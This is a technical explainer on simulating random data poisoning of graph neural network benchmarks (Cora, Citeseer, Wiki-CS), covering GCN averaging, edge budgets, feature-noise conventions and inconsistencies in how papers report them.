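# Simulating non-targeted data poisoning on graph learning benchmarks, and what the results show about robustness

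## The task, the terms and the three benchmark graphs

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, web pages joined by hyperlinks or people who know each other. It predicts something about each item from that item's description and the descriptions of nearby items in the network. Real networks contain errors, and a model that relies on links also picks up the errors in them. A common way to measure the effect is to damage a clean public dataset at random, train the model on the damaged copy and see how far its accuracy falls. This test simulates non-targeted data poisoning, which is called poisoning because the data are damaged before training and non-targeted because the damage is placed at random.

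Zhou, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a typical test of this kind in *Graph Denoising with Framelet Regularizer*. Their motivating case was the early Covid-19 outbreak, when anxious patients might overstate their symptoms, which corrupts the descriptions of patients, and others might hide where they had been, which corrupts the links between patients. To imitate both, they applied noise at a nominal 25% to the descriptions and links of three public graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Wiki-CS, keeping the number of links unchanged. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy a denoising method could recover. Researchers still use all three graphs as benchmarks, as in *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching for Few-Shot Graph Learning* (2026).

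### Node classification and the graph convolutional network

The task in these tests is node classification. A few nodes in a graph are labeled with their class, and the model has to predict the class of the rest. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise. Edges here have no direction, so A is symmetric. Each row of the feature matrix X describes one node as a list of numbers.

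In Cora, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which of 1,433 words occur in each paper. The classes are seven research topics. Under the usual split, the model trains on 20 labeled papers per topic, 140 in all, or about 5% of the papers.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, would treat this as 2,708 separate texts and ignore A. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) proposed the graph convolutional network (GCN), now the standard undefended baseline. A GCN layer replaces each node's features with a weighted average of its own features and its neighbours'. It then multiplies the result by a matrix of trainable weights and, in the hidden layer, sets negative values to zero (called ReLU).

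The averaging weights come from the graph alone. Let d(i) be the number of neighbours of node i plus one, the extra one standing for the node itself. The weight between neighbours i and j is then 1/√(d(i)·d(j)), and the weight of a node on itself is 1/d(i). These weights do not add up to exactly one, so "average" is slightly loose, though everyone uses the word. With the weights collected in a matrix Â, the usual two-layer network is

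Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ ),

where softmax turns each row into class probabilities. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to reduce the error on the labelled nodes only. Since the averaging happens twice, each prediction draws on nodes up to two edges away.

A four-node example shows what the averaging does. Papers 1, 2 and 3 are about neural networks, and each is connected to the other two. Paper 4 is about learning theory and is connected only to paper 3. The only feature is whether the text contains the word "neuron", which appears in papers 1 and 3.

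| Paper | Topic | Feature | After one averaging step | Same step, with edge 1–2 replaced by edge 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural networks | 1 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 2 | neural networks | 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 3 | neural networks | 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | learning theory | 0 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

In the original graph, papers 1 and 2 have d = 3 and paper 3 has d = 4, so the new value for paper 2 is 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/√12, or about 0.62. Paper 4 has d = 2 and gets 1 × 1/√8 from paper 3, or about 0.35. An MLP receives the same input, zero, for papers 2 and 4, so it must give both the same label. After one averaging step, any threshold between 0.35 and 0.54 classifies all four papers correctly.

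The last column shows that deleting one edge and inserting another is enough to undo this. The graph still has four edges, but papers 2 and 4 now have the same feature and matching neighbours, so no number of GCN layers could separate them.

The averaging helped because most edges in the original graph join papers on the same topic. The share of edges that do so, called the graph's homophily, was 3/4 in the original example and 2/4 after the swap. When homophily is high, neighbours mostly share a class, so averaging preserves the features typical of that class and partly cancels the random variation between individual texts. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network without the averaging reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a two-layer GCN.

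The same mechanism is also a weakness. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, point out that an attacker can change the prediction for a node without altering its features or edges, because changes elsewhere in the graph reach it through its neighbours. Random damage also reaches nodes this way.

### Poisoning and evasion

In an evasion test, the model trains on the clean graph and is then tested on a graph that the experimenter has damaged. In a poisoning test, the model is both trained and tested on the damaged graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) expresses the difference in terms of the model's weights θ. If A is the clean adjacency matrix and A′ the damaged one, θ minimises the training error on A under evasion and on A′ under poisoning.

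The distinction matters in practice. In one experiment, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges of a citation graph with an attack optimised to disrupt training. Weights learned on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the damaged one. Weights learned on the damaged graph scored only 52%, even on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm came through training, so an evasion test would not have detected it. The harm from random damage may not divide in the same way, because random damage isn't designed to disrupt learning, but this example is reason enough to state which of the two tests a robustness figure comes from.

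With photographs, an experimenter can poison the training images and keep a separate clean set for testing. This is harder with Cora, Citeseer and Wiki-CS, because each is a single graph that includes the test nodes. The model uses the test nodes' features and edges in its averaging during training, and only their labels are hidden. This set-up is called transductive learning.

Poisoning a benchmark graph therefore damages both the training data and the test data. If the noise falls evenly over Cora's papers, about 95% of the damaged feature values belong to papers whose labels the model never receives, and many of those are test papers. A fall in accuracy combines two effects: the model has learned worse weights, and it has to classify nodes whose own words and citations are now partly false. Better training could in principle correct the first effect, but the second may involve information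 that the noise has destroyed.

### The edge budget

Robustness studies limit the damage to the graph with an edge budget Δ, the largest number of edges that may be inserted or deleted. The limit is usually written ‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, where the left-hand side counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The bound is 2Δ because A is symmetric, so each edge occupies two entries. In the four-paper example, moving an edge by removing 1–2 and adding 2–4 changes four entries and uses a budget of two, whereas only deleting 1–2 would use a budget of one.

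*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020) and *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Lai and colleagues, 2023) omit the factor of two and set the limit at Δ. Taken literally for a symmetric matrix, their formula allows half as many edge changes for the same Δ. Both papers may well count edges in practice and simplify only the notation, but only their code would show whether they do.

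Attacks often face constraints beyond the budget. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid changes that leave a node with no edges, and they allow the distribution of degrees (the number of neighbours each node has) to shift only slightly, so that the attack stays hard to notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues drop such conditions and limit attacks only by the budget. A random test has no attacker who needs to hide, so it has no obvious need for these conditions. However, it may isolate some nodes, which Zügner and Günnemann's rules forbid, and two results at the same budget can differ for that reason.

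### Two meanings of "non-targeted"

Zhou and colleagues call their procedure "non-targeted data pollution", by which they mean random damage rather than the hostile attacks that most work on graph robustness considers. Much of that work uses "non-targeted" differently. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen node, while an untargeted or non-targeted attack aims to lower accuracy over all test nodes and may be carefully optimised. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (Eliasof, Murari and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way when it calls Metattack, the optimised poisoning method of Zügner and Günnemann, a "non-targeted global graph attack". Han and colleagues use "Untargeted" in the same sense in their title. Shanthamallu and colleagues use "non-targeted poisoning attacks" for methods ranging from random edge insertion to gradient-based optimisation.

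The two senses describe tests of very different severity. Han and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora with a budget of 5% of the edges. Its clean accuracy was 84.6%. DICE, a simple baseline that deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes, lowered it to 82.8%, while their strongest optimised attack lowered it to 67.0%. Even DICE is harsher than random edge changes, because it uses the true labels to choose its edges. A defence reported to withstand "non-targeted poisoning" may therefore have been tested against an attack that lowers accuracy by less than two points or by more than seventeen. It is safer to reserve *non-targeted poisoning* for random corruption before training, aimed at no particular node, label or model, and to call a perturbation optimised to lower accuracy over all test nodes a *global attack*.

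### Cora, Citeseer and Wiki-CS

Cora and Citeseer are citation networks that were already standard when Kipf and Welling used them. Mernyei and Cangea (2020) built the third graph, Wiki-CS, partly because the older benchmarks were so similar to each other. They took computer-science articles from an August 2019 copy of Wikipedia and connected them by their hyperlinks. They derived ten classes from a cleaned-up version of Wikipedia's category system and dropped articles that fell into more than one class.

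| | Cora | Citeseer | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 papers | 3,327 papers | 11,701 articles |
| Edges, as usually quoted | 5,429 | 4,732 | 216,123 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean degree | 4.00 | 2.84 | 36.94 |
| Features | 1,433 binary word indicators | 3,703 binary word indicators | 300 decimal values, the average of the article's word embeddings |
| Usual split (training / validation / test) | 140 / 500 / 1,000 | 120 / 500 / 1,000 | 20 official training splits with one shared test set of about half the nodes |

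The graphs have different kinds of features, so "noise" can't mean the same thing for all of them. A word indicator is 0 or 1, so the natural error is a flip. The Wiki-CS features come from GloVe, a method that represents each word as a vector of numbers and gives similar vectors to words with similar uses. Mernyei and Cangea averaged the vectors of all the words in an article. The resulting values are continuous, so the natural error is a small random shift.

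The graphs also differ in how much a single edge counts. When a model takes a plain average of a node and its neighbours, each neighbour gets a quarter of the weight for a Citeseer paper with three neighbours, and less than 3% for a Wiki-CS article with 37. One false edge can therefore change a Citeseer paper's representation considerably, but will barely change that of a typical Wiki-CS article.

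Homophily varies as well. For every node, Mernyei and Cangea calculated the proportion of its neighbours that belong to its own class. In the citation networks almost two-thirds of all nodes have neighbours of their own class only. The distribution for Wiki-CS is much more even, so its articles often have mixed neighbourhoods before anyone adds noise. (This is a measure per node, and it can differ from the share of edges. In the original four-paper graph the proportions are 1, 1, 2/3 and 0, with a mean of 2/3, while the share of edges is 3/4.)

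They also trained models to distinguish real Wiki-CS links from randomly chosen pairs of articles. An MLP that used only the features of the two articles reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, meaning it ranked a real link above a random pair about 98% of the time. With only 10,000 training examples of each kind, the figure was still 0.92. Random false edges in Wiki-CS are thus easy to recognise as long as the features are clean, so a method that removes them has solved a fairly easy problem. The problem is harder when the features are noisy too.

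It is better to load the published splits than to rebuild them from the stated percentages, because the percentages don't all match the node counts reported elsewhere. Mernyei and Cangea describe each official split as 5% of the nodes for training, 22.5% for deciding when to stop training, 22.5% for validation and 50% for testing. *TAGLAS* (2024), a collection of graph datasets with text, lists 580, 1,769 and 5,847 nodes for training, validation and testing in the first split, which makes the validation set about 15% of the graph. If the early-stopping set takes all the remaining nodes, it has 3,505 of them, or 30%.

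Zhou and colleagues applied the citation-network recipe to all three graphs instead of using the official splits. On Wiki-CS, they therefore trained on 200 labels, about a third of the official number, and tested on 1,000 nodes. Their Wiki-CS accuracies, clean or noisy, are therefore not comparable with results on the official splits. The smaller test set also makes each measurement less precise. At an accuracy near 80%, the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 test nodes and about 0.5 with 5,847.

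Mernyei and Cangea's table swaps the label rates for Cora and Citeseer, listing 3.6% for Cora and 5.2% for Citeseer. Kipf and Welling's table gives the correct rates, which are 5.2% for Cora (140 of 2,708 nodes) and 3.6% for Citeseer (120 of 3,327).

### How many edges is 5%?

An edge budget is usually given as a percentage of a graph's edges, but papers report different edge totals for Cora and Citeseer. Kipf and Welling give 5,429 and 4,732, taken from an earlier paper, and Zhou and colleagues repeat these figures. Shanthamallu and colleagues give 5,278 and 4,614 for the same numbers of nodes. The higher figures most likely count every citation link as listed, including repeats, whereas a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones can hold only one edge per pair of papers.

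Some software libraries list twice the number of edges. The documentation of PyTorch Geometric's loader for these graphs, *torch_geometric.datasets.Planetoid*, lists 10,556 edges for Cora and 9,104 for Citeseer. The library stores each edge once in each direction, so the real totals are 5,278 and 4,552. DeepHypergraph lists 10,858 for Cora in *Source code for dhg.data.planetoid* and 9,464 for Citeseer on its *Citeseer* page, exactly twice the older totals. Zhou and colleagues took some default settings from PyTorch Geometric. If they also loaded Cora from there, their model trained on 5,278 edges, not the 5,429 they describe.

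Attack papers often first reduce the graph to its largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which a path of edges connects every pair. Han and colleagues report 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges in this component for Cora, and 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges for Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann report the same number of nodes for Citeseer but 3,757 edges.

| Graph and version | Edges | 5% budget, in whole edges | Source of the count |
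|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, links as usually quoted | 5,429 | 271 | Kipf and Welling |
| Cora, lower count | 5,278 | 263 | Shanthamallu and colleagues |
| Cora, largest component | 5,069 | 253 | Han and colleagues |
| Citeseer, links as usually quoted | 4,732 | 236 | Kipf and Welling |
| Citeseer, lower count | 4,614 | 230 | Shanthamallu and colleagues |
| Citeseer, half the stored entries | 4,552 | 227 | PyTorch Geometric |
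| Citeseer, largest component | 3,757 | 187 | Zügner and Günnemann |
| Citeseer, largest component | 3,668 | 183 | Han and colleagues |

For Cora, the largest and smallest budgets differ by only 18 edges. For Citeseer, the budget is more than a fifth smaller on the component, 183 edges instead of 236. The test is no milder, though, because the component also has far fewer nodes, and the budget rises from about 7 changed edges per 100 nodes to nearly 9. The component leaves out 1,217 papers, over a third of Citeseer, which either have no citations in the dataset or belong to small separate clusters. The GCN classifies a paper with no neighbours using only that paper's words, so deleting edges cannot hurt the prediction. Accuracy on the whole graph and accuracy on the component are therefore measured on different sets of papers.

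Zügner and Günnemann used yet another graph, Cora-ML, which they call "Cora" in one table heading. It has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so a 5% budget is 399 edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran experiments on Cora-ML, so their figures are not directly comparable with results for the 2,708-paper Cora.

Mernyei and Cangea, Zhou and colleagues, and *TAGLAS* all give the usual total of 216,123 edges for Wiki-CS. The page for *WikiCSDataset*, the loader in the Deep Graph Library (DGL), gives 431,726 and explains that the library adds the reverse of every edge and removes duplicates. Someone who takes 5% of that larger figure and changes that many undirected edges will alter 21,586 rather than 10,806, so a budget reported as 5% is actually about 10%. The same mistake is possible with PyTorch Geometric's figure for Cora.

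DGL's total is also 520 short of twice 216,123. The gap could come from either 520 links that join an article to itself or 260 pairs that appear twice in the original list. Links from an article to itself matter in a noise test because deleting one removes no neighbour, and a GCN adds its own self-connection to every node. One can count the edges in any library by setting the diagonal of A to zero, checking that the matrix is symmetric, adding up its entries and dividing by two. Reporting that total next to the percentage lets a reader work out exactly how many edges the experiment changed.

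## Adding noise to node features: binary flips and Gaussian noise

Zhou and colleagues matched the noise to the type of feature. They put 25% "random binary noise" on the features of Cora and Citeseer, which are word indicators and can only flip. For Wiki-CS, whose decimal features can shift by any amount, they added a random number to each feature, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25.

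The 25% and 0.25 settings measure different things despite the matching numbers. The 25% is a share, presumably of feature entries. The 0.25 is the rough size of the random change to each of the 300 features of every article, in the units of the word embeddings. The severity of either setting depends on the data.

### Where the recipe comes from

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used binary flips first, in *How Framelets Enhance Graph Neural Networks*. Their model uses framelets, which are related to wavelets and split a signal on a graph into smooth and rapidly varying parts. To test the model, they changed randomly chosen feature entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a larger citation network. They explained that this noise matches the binary features of the three graphs.

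That explanation fails for Pubmed. *Quasi-Framelets* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes Pubmed's features as TF-IDF weights, decimals between 0 and 1 that are high for words frequent in one paper and rare in the others. A weight of 0.03 has no opposite value, so Yang and colleagues used Gaussian noise for Pubmed and binary noise for their main tests on Cora and Citeseer. Zhou and colleagues had also chosen the noise by feature type when they treated the citation graphs differently from Wiki-CS. *Generalized Laplacian Regularized Framelet Graph Neural Networks* (Shao, Han and colleagues, 2023) did the same, putting binary noise on 5% to 20% of the features of Cora and of Chameleon, a graph with binary features in which most neighbours belong to different classes.

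Junbin Gao is an author of all four papers, so their agreement reflects the convention of one group of collaborators and is weak evidence that the field has settled on a standard.

### What 25% does to a sparse text

A Cora paper contains on average about 18 of the 1,433 dictionary words (the entries of X sum to 49,216 across 2,708 papers). Nearly 99% of the entries are zeros, so nearly all random flips add words that the paper doesn't contain.

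If the experimenter flips every entry independently with probability 0.25, then on average 13.5 of the 18 true words (18 × 0.75) remain marked as present, and about 354 of the 1,415 absent words (1,415 × 0.25) are wrongly marked as present. Of the roughly 367 words now marked, fewer than 4% are actually in the paper.

"25% binary noise" could also mean redrawing 25% of the entries, each by a fair coin toss. Half of the redrawn entries keep their old value, so only 12.5% of entries change. The paper then keeps about 16 true words and gains about 177 false ones, half as many as before.

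The noise rate could also have a much milder meaning. Zhou and colleagues express edge noise as a share of existing edges. Applied to words, the same rule would change 4.5 entries per paper, a quarter of the 18 words present, split between deletions and insertions.

| Corruption of a Cora paper with 18 words | True words kept | False words added | Share of the resulting words that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
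| Flip each entry with probability 0.01 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 56% |
| Flip each entry with probability 0.05 | 17.1 | 70.8 | 19% |
| Redraw 25% of entries by coin toss | 15.8 | 176.9 | 8% |
| Flip each entry with probability 0.25 | 13.5 | 353.8 | 4% |
| Change entries equal to 25% of the words, half deletions and half insertions | 15.8 | 2.3 | 88% |

In Cora, where a paper has about 18 of 1,433 possible words, false words outnumber true ones once the flip rate exceeds 18/1,433, or about 1.3%. Even 5%, the lowest level that Yang et al. and Shao et al. tested, is heavy noise if it means a flip rate. Citeseer is even sparser, with about 32 of 3,703 words per paper, so a flip rate of 25% leaves a paper with about 24 true words and more than 900 false ones.

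The text is still informative at that point, because a word the paper uses is three times as likely to be marked present as a word it doesn't use. But the contrast between topics is weaker. Suppose a paper on one topic uses six of 50 words typical of that topic, while a paper on another topic uses one. After flipping at 25%, the expected counts are 15.5 and 13.0. The gap has shrunk from 5 to 2.5, and the count for a single paper now varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 3.1. One paper's words are therefore weak evidence of its topic, though the words of many papers together still provide a good deal of information.

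### Which meaning did the experiments use?

The description by Zhou and colleagues fits several of these procedures. The earlier paper by Zheng and colleagues is clearer about the operation. They say that they change an entry to its opposite, which rules out redrawing it by coin toss. But they label the noise level as the proportion of "distorted nodes or edges", which would make it a share of papers, not of entries. The README for their code, which mingli-ai published under the paper's title, *How Framelets Enhance Graph Neural Networks*, lists commands for the clean node and graph classification experiments but none for the noise experiments.

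Yang and colleagues first describe the noise level as a percentage of poisoned features and later, in the same paper, as a percentage of poisoned nodes. Under the second description, 25% noise would leave the text of 2,031 of Cora's 2,708 papers intact and damage the other 677 to an unstated degree. Shao and colleagues "assign binary noise" to a proportion of the features, which describes redrawing the values at least as well as flipping them.

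The accuracy at the 50% level doesn't rule out the flip procedure. Flipping every entry with probability 0.5 would make the whole feature matrix random and unrelated to the papers. Yang and colleagues report 54.5% for a GCN on Cora at this level, far better than guessing among seven topics. However, a GCN can learn from random features by memorising the pattern of each labelled paper and detecting traces of it in papers up to two edges away. Some of the 54.5% could therefore come from citations and labels alone.

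It is safest to run both the flip and the coin-toss versions in a replication. In a new test, experimenters can make clear which version they used by reporting, alongside the percentage, the mean number of ones per node before and after the noise, and how many of the original ones remain.

### Separate rates for ones and zeros

A single flip rate is a problem because it treats ones and zeros alike, although zeros are about 80 times as common. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, met the same problem while building proofs of robustness that rely on adding random noise to a model's input. They point out that a flip rate of 1% on the adjacency matrix of Cora-ML would give each node about 28 random edges, when the average node has six real ones. They add that word features have the same problem.

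Their remedy is to give ones and zeros separate rates. For an entry xᵢ, the probability of a flip is

Pr(flip) = p₋^(xᵢ) · p₊^(1 − xᵢ).

Because of the exponents, the formula reduces to p₋, the probability of deleting a word, when xᵢ is 1. When xᵢ is 0, it reduces to p₊, the probability of inserting one. Setting p₋ = p₊ gives the ordinary single-rate flip.

To keep the expected number of words constant, insertions must balance deletions. For a paper with k of d possible words this requires

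k · p₋ = (d − k) · p₊, so p₊ = p₋ · k / (d − k).

On Cora, with k = 18, d = 1,433 and a deletion rate of 0.25, the insertion rate is 0.25 × 18/1,415, or about 0.0032. An average paper loses 4.5 words and gains 4.5 false ones, so three quarters of its words are still true. In the 50-topic-word example, the expected counts become 4.6 and 0.9, with standard deviations of about 1.1 and 0.6, and the topics remain easy to tell apart. "25% noise" in this sense is a very different test from a single flip rate of 25%.

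Using the same insertion rate for all papers lengthens short texts and shortens long ones. For example, a paper with 5 words ends up with about 8, and a paper with 30 words ends up with about 27. Computing p₊ from each paper's own k avoids this.

It also changes how common each word is. With p₊ = 0.0032, every word gains up to nine false occurrences across Cora. A word found in ten papers loses only 2.5 true occurrences, so it becomes more common, while a word found in 500 loses 125 and becomes rarer. The experimenter can preserve each word's frequency by setting its insertion rate to p₋ · f/(1 − f), where f is the share of papers that contain the word. The false words then resemble the vocabulary of real papers, so a model can't identify them by their rarity alone.

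### Gaussian noise and the spread of the features

A standard deviation of 0.25 means little until one compares it with the spread of the features themselves. Let s be the standard deviation of one feature across all articles, and σ that of the noise. The noisy feature has variance s² + σ², and its correlation with the clean feature is s/√(s² + σ²). At σ = 0.25 this gives:

| Spread s of the clean feature | Noise as a share of the total variance | Correlation with the clean feature |
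|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 86% | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.20 |

Zhou and colleagues do not give the spread of the Wiki-CS features, so their noise level alone does not show which row applies. The right row may well be lower than single word vectors would suggest, because each feature is an average over all the words of an article, and averages vary less than individual values. If an article were m words drawn independently, the spread would shrink by a factor of √m. Real articles repeat the words of their subject, so it shrinks by less, but long articles also share many common words, which pull their averages together. Computing the standard deviation of each of the 300 columns takes one line of code, and any report of Gaussian noise should include the result.

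Absolute noise levels can be misleading. On Pubmed, Yang and colleagues use noise with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. These levels are large relative to the dataset's TF-IDF weights, which are mostly zeros and small decimals, even though they sound small for features between 0 and 1. A GCN's accuracy fell from 79.0% on the clean graph to 44.1%, 42.6% and 41.1% at the three levels. Quadrupling the noise lowered accuracy by only three more points because the lowest level had already removed almost all the accuracy the model could lose. A test in that range can hardly distinguish a good defence from a poor one.

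A better method scales the noise to each dimension. The experimenter computes the standard deviation sₖ of each feature k on the clean data, chooses one factor α for all features, and adds noise with standard deviation α · sₖ. All features then lose the same share of their information. Noise makes up about 6% of each feature's variance with α = 0.25 and half with α = 1. Under a fixed σ, noise obscures features with a narrow spread but barely affects those with a wide spread, so the test partly measures which features the model happens to depend on.

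### Normalising before or after the noise

Many pipelines divide each row of a word matrix by its sum, so that long and short papers have the same total weight. A paper with 18 words in the matrix then has 18 entries of 1/18, or about 0.056. Adding noise before this step makes a very different test from adding it after.

If the experimenter flips the features before normalising them, a paper corrupted at 25% has 367 words, each with a weight of 1/367. The row still sums to one, and the true words hold about 4% of the total. If the experimenter normalises first and then writes a 1 for every false word, each false word weighs as much as 18 true ones, and the true words' share drops to about 0.2%. Without normalisation, the true words' share is still about 4%, but corrupted rows are about 20 times as large as clean ones. This matters most when only some nodes are noisy, because a single corrupted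 paper will then outweigh its clean neighbours in the GCN's average.

Whether noise is added before or after row normalisation also matters for Gaussian noise, and may explain an odd result. Yang and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise on Cora, at levels they write as 5.0, 10.0 and 20.0. At 5.0 their best configuration reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 71.6% under 15% binary noise. If 5.0 stands for 0.05, as it does in their Pubmed test, the noise would barely disturb raw indicators of 0 and 1, but after row normalisation it would be about as large as the value for a word that is present. A literal standard deviation of 5 would also account for the low accuracy.

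Dividing each row by its sum is unsuitable for Wiki-CS, whose features can be negative. Noise of standard deviation 0.25 on 300 features typically shifts the row sum by about 4.3 in either direction, and dividing by a sum near zero would make the values in that row extremely large. Standardising each column with the mean and standard deviation of the clean data avoids this problem.

### Why averaging over neighbours removes noise

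If n nodes carry independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error of their plain average has standard deviation σ/√n. A GCN layer averages a node with its neighbours, so n is roughly the mean degree plus one, which is 5 on Cora, 3.8 on Citeseer and 38 on Wiki-CS. Even before training, one averaging step reduces the noise by factors of about 2.2, 2.0 and 6.2 respectively. On a typical Wiki-CS article, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 falls to about 0.04.

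Averaging over neighbours also reduces the noise from binary flips, even though this noise does not have mean zero (a 0 can only go up and a 1 can only go down). With flip rate p, the expected value of a noisy entry is p + (1 − 2p)x, where x is the clean value. The average over neighbours therefore approaches a shrunken copy of the clean average plus a constant, and the trainable weights can undo both. In the topic-word example, averaging over five papers on the same topic leaves the gap at 2.5 and lowers the standard deviation from 3.1 to 1.4. At p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so the noisy entries carry no information about x and averaging cannot recover it.

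Zhou and colleagues describe the same effect as an optimisation problem. Let L̃ be the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a signal differs between neighbours. They look for a signal U that stays close to the transformed features XW but changes little along edges:

minimise tr(UᵀL̃U) + ‖U − XW‖².

The exact solution is (I + L̃)⁻¹XW. Replacing the inverse with its first-order approximation, I − L̃, gives a GCN's averaging step without the activation function. This approximation is accurate only for smooth signals. If L̃ multiplies a signal by λ, which is small for smooth signals, the exact solution scales the signal by 1/(1 + λ) and the GCN step scales it by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.1 these factors are 0.91 and 0.90, but at λ = 1.5 they are 0.40 and −0.50. So a GCN denoises implicitly, but it is not the best denoiser even by this criterion.

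How much noise the averaging removes depends on several conditions.

The noise-reduction factors above apply to nodes of average degree. For a paper with one neighbour, the noise falls by at most a factor of 1.4, and for an isolated Citeseer paper it doesn't fall at all. Uneven weights reduce the benefit further. If a paper's only neighbour is a hub with 99 edges, the GCN gives the paper itself a weight of 0.50 and the hub 0.07, so the noise relative to the total weight falls by only about 11%.

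Averaging over N nodes can reduce independent noise by a factor of at most √N. For a cluster of three papers with no links to the rest of the graph, that limit is about 1.7, however many layers the network has.

A second averaging step helps less than the first because it reuses many of the same nodes. For paper 1 in the four-paper graph of the previous section, the first step lowers the noise to 55% of its original level and the second only to 52%. Even on a large tree where every node has four neighbours, two steps reduce the noise by a factor of 3.4, instead of the 5 they would achieve if the second step helped as much as the first. Adding many more layers eventually removes the differences between classes as well as the noise.

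**Homophily.** Averaging also dilutes the signal when neighbours belong to other classes. Suppose there are two equally distinct classes and each node has four neighbours, a share h of them from its own class. One averaging step multiplies the class signal by (1 + 4(2h − 1))/5 and divides the noise by 2.2, so it improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if h exceeds about 0.65. For nodes with 37 neighbours, the threshold is about 0.57. Shao and colleagues list an average share of 0.825 for Cora, well above both thresholds, and 0.247 for Chameleon. Chameleon has five classes, so the two-class formula doesn't apply exactly, but plain averaging clearly mixes far more signal from other classes into each node there than on Cora.

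Citeseer has sparser text and fewer neighbours per node than Cora, so it should be the more fragile of the two citation graphs, and Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Under 25% binary noise, a GCN's accuracy fell by about 21 points on Cora (81.5% to 61.0%) and about 31 points on Citeseer (70.3% to 39.4%), using the published clean accuracies as the baseline.

Whether noise is independent between nodes matters as much as the amount of noise. In another experiment on Cora, Yang and colleagues built noise only from the most jagged patterns on the graph, those with the largest λ. Their model can delete such patterns, and with 500 of them contaminated it still scored between 80% and 82%, close to its clean accuracy. The older framelet model of Zheng and colleagues fell as low as 27%. Independent noise spreads evenly over all 2,708 patterns, including the smooth ones that carry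 the topics, so removing the 500 most jagged ones would leave over four fifths of the noise in place. A model's accuracy under structured noise is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under the independent noise of the usual test.

The denoiser of Zhou and colleagues also assumes that the observed signal is the clean one plus Gaussian noise. Binary flips violate this assumption at the input, but the denoising layers come after the first graph convolution, where each hidden value is a weighted sum over hundreds of flipped entries from several papers. Sums of many small independent errors are approximately Gaussian, so heavy flipping may suit the method better than it first appears. Balanced two-rate noise makes only a few words per paper wrong, so the approximation is less accurate.

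### Swapping whole feature vectors

Some real errors do not resemble independent noise. For instance, a database may attach the wrong abstract to a paper. Simulating this error means giving a node the complete feature vector of another node. Zheng and colleagues allow for such errors in their formal noise model, y = Px + ε, where y is the observed features, P may permute features between nodes, and ε is entry-wise noise. Their feature-noise experiment tests only the entry-wise part.

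A 25% swap test on Cora picks 677 papers at random and shuffles their feature rows among them. Every row is still the text of a real paper, so the number of words, their frequencies and the way they occur together are unchanged. A model can therefore detect a swapped row only from the mismatch between its text and the paper's citations.

The errors within a swapped row all point towards the donor paper's topic, so they are not independent and do not have mean zero. With seven topics of equal size, about six donors in seven would come from a different topic. A row from one of these donors is convincing evidence for the wrong class, whereas 354 random false words give little evidence for any class.

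A swap at 25% also leaves three quarters of the papers untouched, whereas bit flips at 25% degrade every paper by about the same amount. Averaging over neighbours then reduces the damage, because the true texts still outweigh the swapped ones in most neighbourhoods. In a group of five papers, a node and its four neighbours, the chance that none has a swapped row is about 24%, and the chance that three or more do is about 10%. An MLP doesn't use neighbours, so it will misclassify most of the swapped papers.

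A flip test and a swap test can therefore produce the same average accuracy for different reasons. Flips can make predictions less certain across all nodes, while swaps can cause confident errors on a minority of them. Reporting accuracy separately for swapped and unswapped nodes shows the difference. A defence that smooths small errors may work well against flips but do little against swaps, which require it to recognise that a whole feature row belongs to another node.

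### Are equal percentages comparable?

They are not, and the correlation between clean and noisy features gives an idea of how far apart they can be. For a word that occurs in a share f of the papers, a flip rate of p gives a correlation of

(1 − 2p) · √( f(1 − f) / (q(1 − q)) ), where q = p + (1 − 2p)f

is the share of papers that contain the word after the noise. The table applies this to a Cora word of average frequency, f = 18/1,433. It then gives the spread that a Wiki-CS feature would need for Gaussian noise of 0.25 to be equally severe.

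| Binary noise on Cora | Correlation with the clean entry | Wiki-CS spread at which σ = 0.25 is equally severe |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate 1% | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Flip rate 5% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Redraw 25% by coin toss | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Flip rate 25% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Delete 25% of words, insert as many | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The matching spread ranges from 0.03 to 0.28, depending on what "25%" means. If the typical Wiki-CS feature has a spread of 0.1, for example, Gaussian noise of 0.25 is milder than the 25% flip or the coin-toss redraw, but much harsher than balanced deletion and insertion.

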